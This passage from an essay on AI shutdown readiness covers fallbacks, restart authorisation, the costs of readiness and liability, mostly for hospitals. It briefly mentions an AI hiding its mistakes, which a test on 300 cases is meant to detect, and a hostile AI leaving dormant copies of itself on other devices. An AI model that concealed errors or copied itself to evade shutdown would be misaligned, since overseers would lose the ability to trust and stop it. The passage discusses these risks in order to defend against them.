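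Several other exercises treat AI as a weapon or a tool. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used two exercises to prepare a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The Bank of England will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

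Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announced a three-hour online exercise for 2 April 2026 that addressed dependence more directly. Participants would test plans against a disruptive AI scenario, partly to identify what they relied on AI for. The organisers do not seem to have published results. The software company Atlassian suggests a simpler drill, in which a team uses AI as much as possible one day and does similar work without it the next. This is easy to run and could expose forgotten skills. But the KAIST volunteers got through four days without AI partly by postponing work, and a team can postpone even more of its work for one day.

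Locked Shields, a military cyberdefence exercise in Tallinn, may be a useful model for testing a fallback. An instructor quoted by the SANS Institute says its main lesson is how to "operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack". A hospital could similarly hide the AI's answers from one ward for a whole shift, while the AI kept running, to measure how well the fallback works. To protect patients, a separate doctor would watch both the AI's and the staff's results and step in if the staff missed something dangerous.

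### When can the AI come back?

None of the 40 laws, standards and policies that Perez surveyed specifies who may authorise switching an AI system back on, or what evidence they need. If a hospital leaves these questions until its AI is off, managers will have to answer them while patients wait and the supplier loses money.

When a system has caused harm by acting faster than people could supervise it, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires investigators to audit everything the system did during that time, repair the harm and redesign the system before it resumes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, and that restoring the network before removing them would recreate the original problem.

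The hospital might require an explanation for the missing errors and a test of its AI scan reader on 300 new cases in which the AI had made a mistake. If the AI reported all 300 mistakes, it probably hides less than 1 per cent of its mistakes, assuming it behaves the same way outside the test. The AI could then return to one ward, with radiologists checking every scan.

Staff also have to transfer the paper records back into the system, and they are likely to mix up patients when they do. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of laboratories in Austria, recommends naming the person who makes the "go/no-go" decision and systematically checking the records after a restart.

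### What readiness is worth

Suppose keeping a working alternative ready would cost a country's hospitals $20 million a year and would cut the cost of a shutdown from $800 million to $300 million. The $500 million saving would justify the spending if the chance of a shutdown were more than 4 per cent a year, since 4 per cent of $500 million is $20 million. At 2 per cent, the expected saving would be only $10 million a year.

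This calculation leaves out a second benefit, which is that readiness lowers the probability of disaster at which a shutdown is justified. If the AI could cause a $10 billion disaster and a shutdown would avert half the loss, readiness cuts this threshold from 16 per cent to 6 per cent. An alarm that implied a 14 per cent chance of disaster would then justify a shutdown.

If officials left the system on after such an alarm, the average loss would be $1.4 billion. If well-prepared hospitals shut it down, the shutdown would cost $300 million and the average loss from the disaster would be $700 million, a total of $1 billion. Readiness would therefore save $400 million per alarm. If there were a 3 per cent chance of such an alarm each year, that would be worth $12 million a year. Readiness would also save $10 million a year in shutdowns that would have happened anyway, so it would be worth $22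 million a year in total, slightly more than it costs.

Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument without numbers, expecting leaders to be more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

### Does a safety net create new problems?

Duplicate systems are expensive, so the hospital can limit the expense by preparing to provide only the most urgent services. They also deteriorate when nobody uses them, which the hospital can limit by giving the fallback a small share of real work every day, such as the 50 scans that radiologists read first.

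Backups can also make a dangerous system harder to stop. AI applications may run across several cloud regions and model providers, as A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out. If engineers stop a suspect model in one region, software designed to prevent outages may restart it in another. This is a strong objection to keeping spare copies of the same model, but it applies much less to human backups such as radiologists. Engineers should ensure that a command to stop a model also disables automatic switching to its copies.

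The hardest objection to answer is that a working fallback may encourage people to rely on AI even more. After a hospital passes one drill, its managers might feel safe enough to put AI in ten more wards, which could be more than the fallback can cover. Economists have long debated a similar worry, that seat belts encourage drivers to take more risks, but seat belts still seem to save lives overall. The hospital could reduce the danger by extending its AI to another ward only after a drill showed that the fallback could cover that ward too.

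### Keeping some work free of AI

NEPIC advises businesses to limit AI in critical processes to uses where a shutdown could not do serious harm. Applying this strictly could itself harm people. If AI caught 50 dangerous prescribing errors a year that a hospital's pharmacists missed, banning it from the pharmacy would harm patients every year to prevent harm from a shutdown that might never happen. The hospital could get most of the AI's benefit by having pharmacists check prescriptions first and the AI check them again.

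The case for a ban on AI is stronger for the few functions that people need in order to recover from a shutdown. These include the controls that switch the AI off, the telephone system used to call staff in, and the procedure for restarting a power grid after a blackout. AI would probably add little to most of them, and losing them would make every other loss worse.

### Who should pay?

Hospitals will spend too little on readiness if most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose the chance of a shutdown is 5 per cent a year, which makes the $500 million saving worth $25 million a year. If hospitals would keep only $150 million of that saving, readiness is worth $7.5 million a year to them, and they won't spend $20 million a year on it. The government could pay the other $12.5 million and the public would still gain, because its share of the saving is worth $17.5 million a year. The government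 should pay only hospitals that pass a drill, so that it doesn't fund fallbacks that don't work.

Governments could instead charge AI suppliers according to how many of their customers have no tested fallback. Suppliers usually have an incentive to make their products hard to leave, and the charge would give them a reason to make leaving easier, though they would probably pass some of it on to customers.

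Courts might hold some organisations liable for failing to keep a fallback ready. In 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A hospital without a fallback for its AI systems might likewise be negligent, even if no other hospital had one. But a patient would have to prove that the lack of a fallback caused the harm, which is difficult when, for example, the harm comes from finding a tumour three months late.
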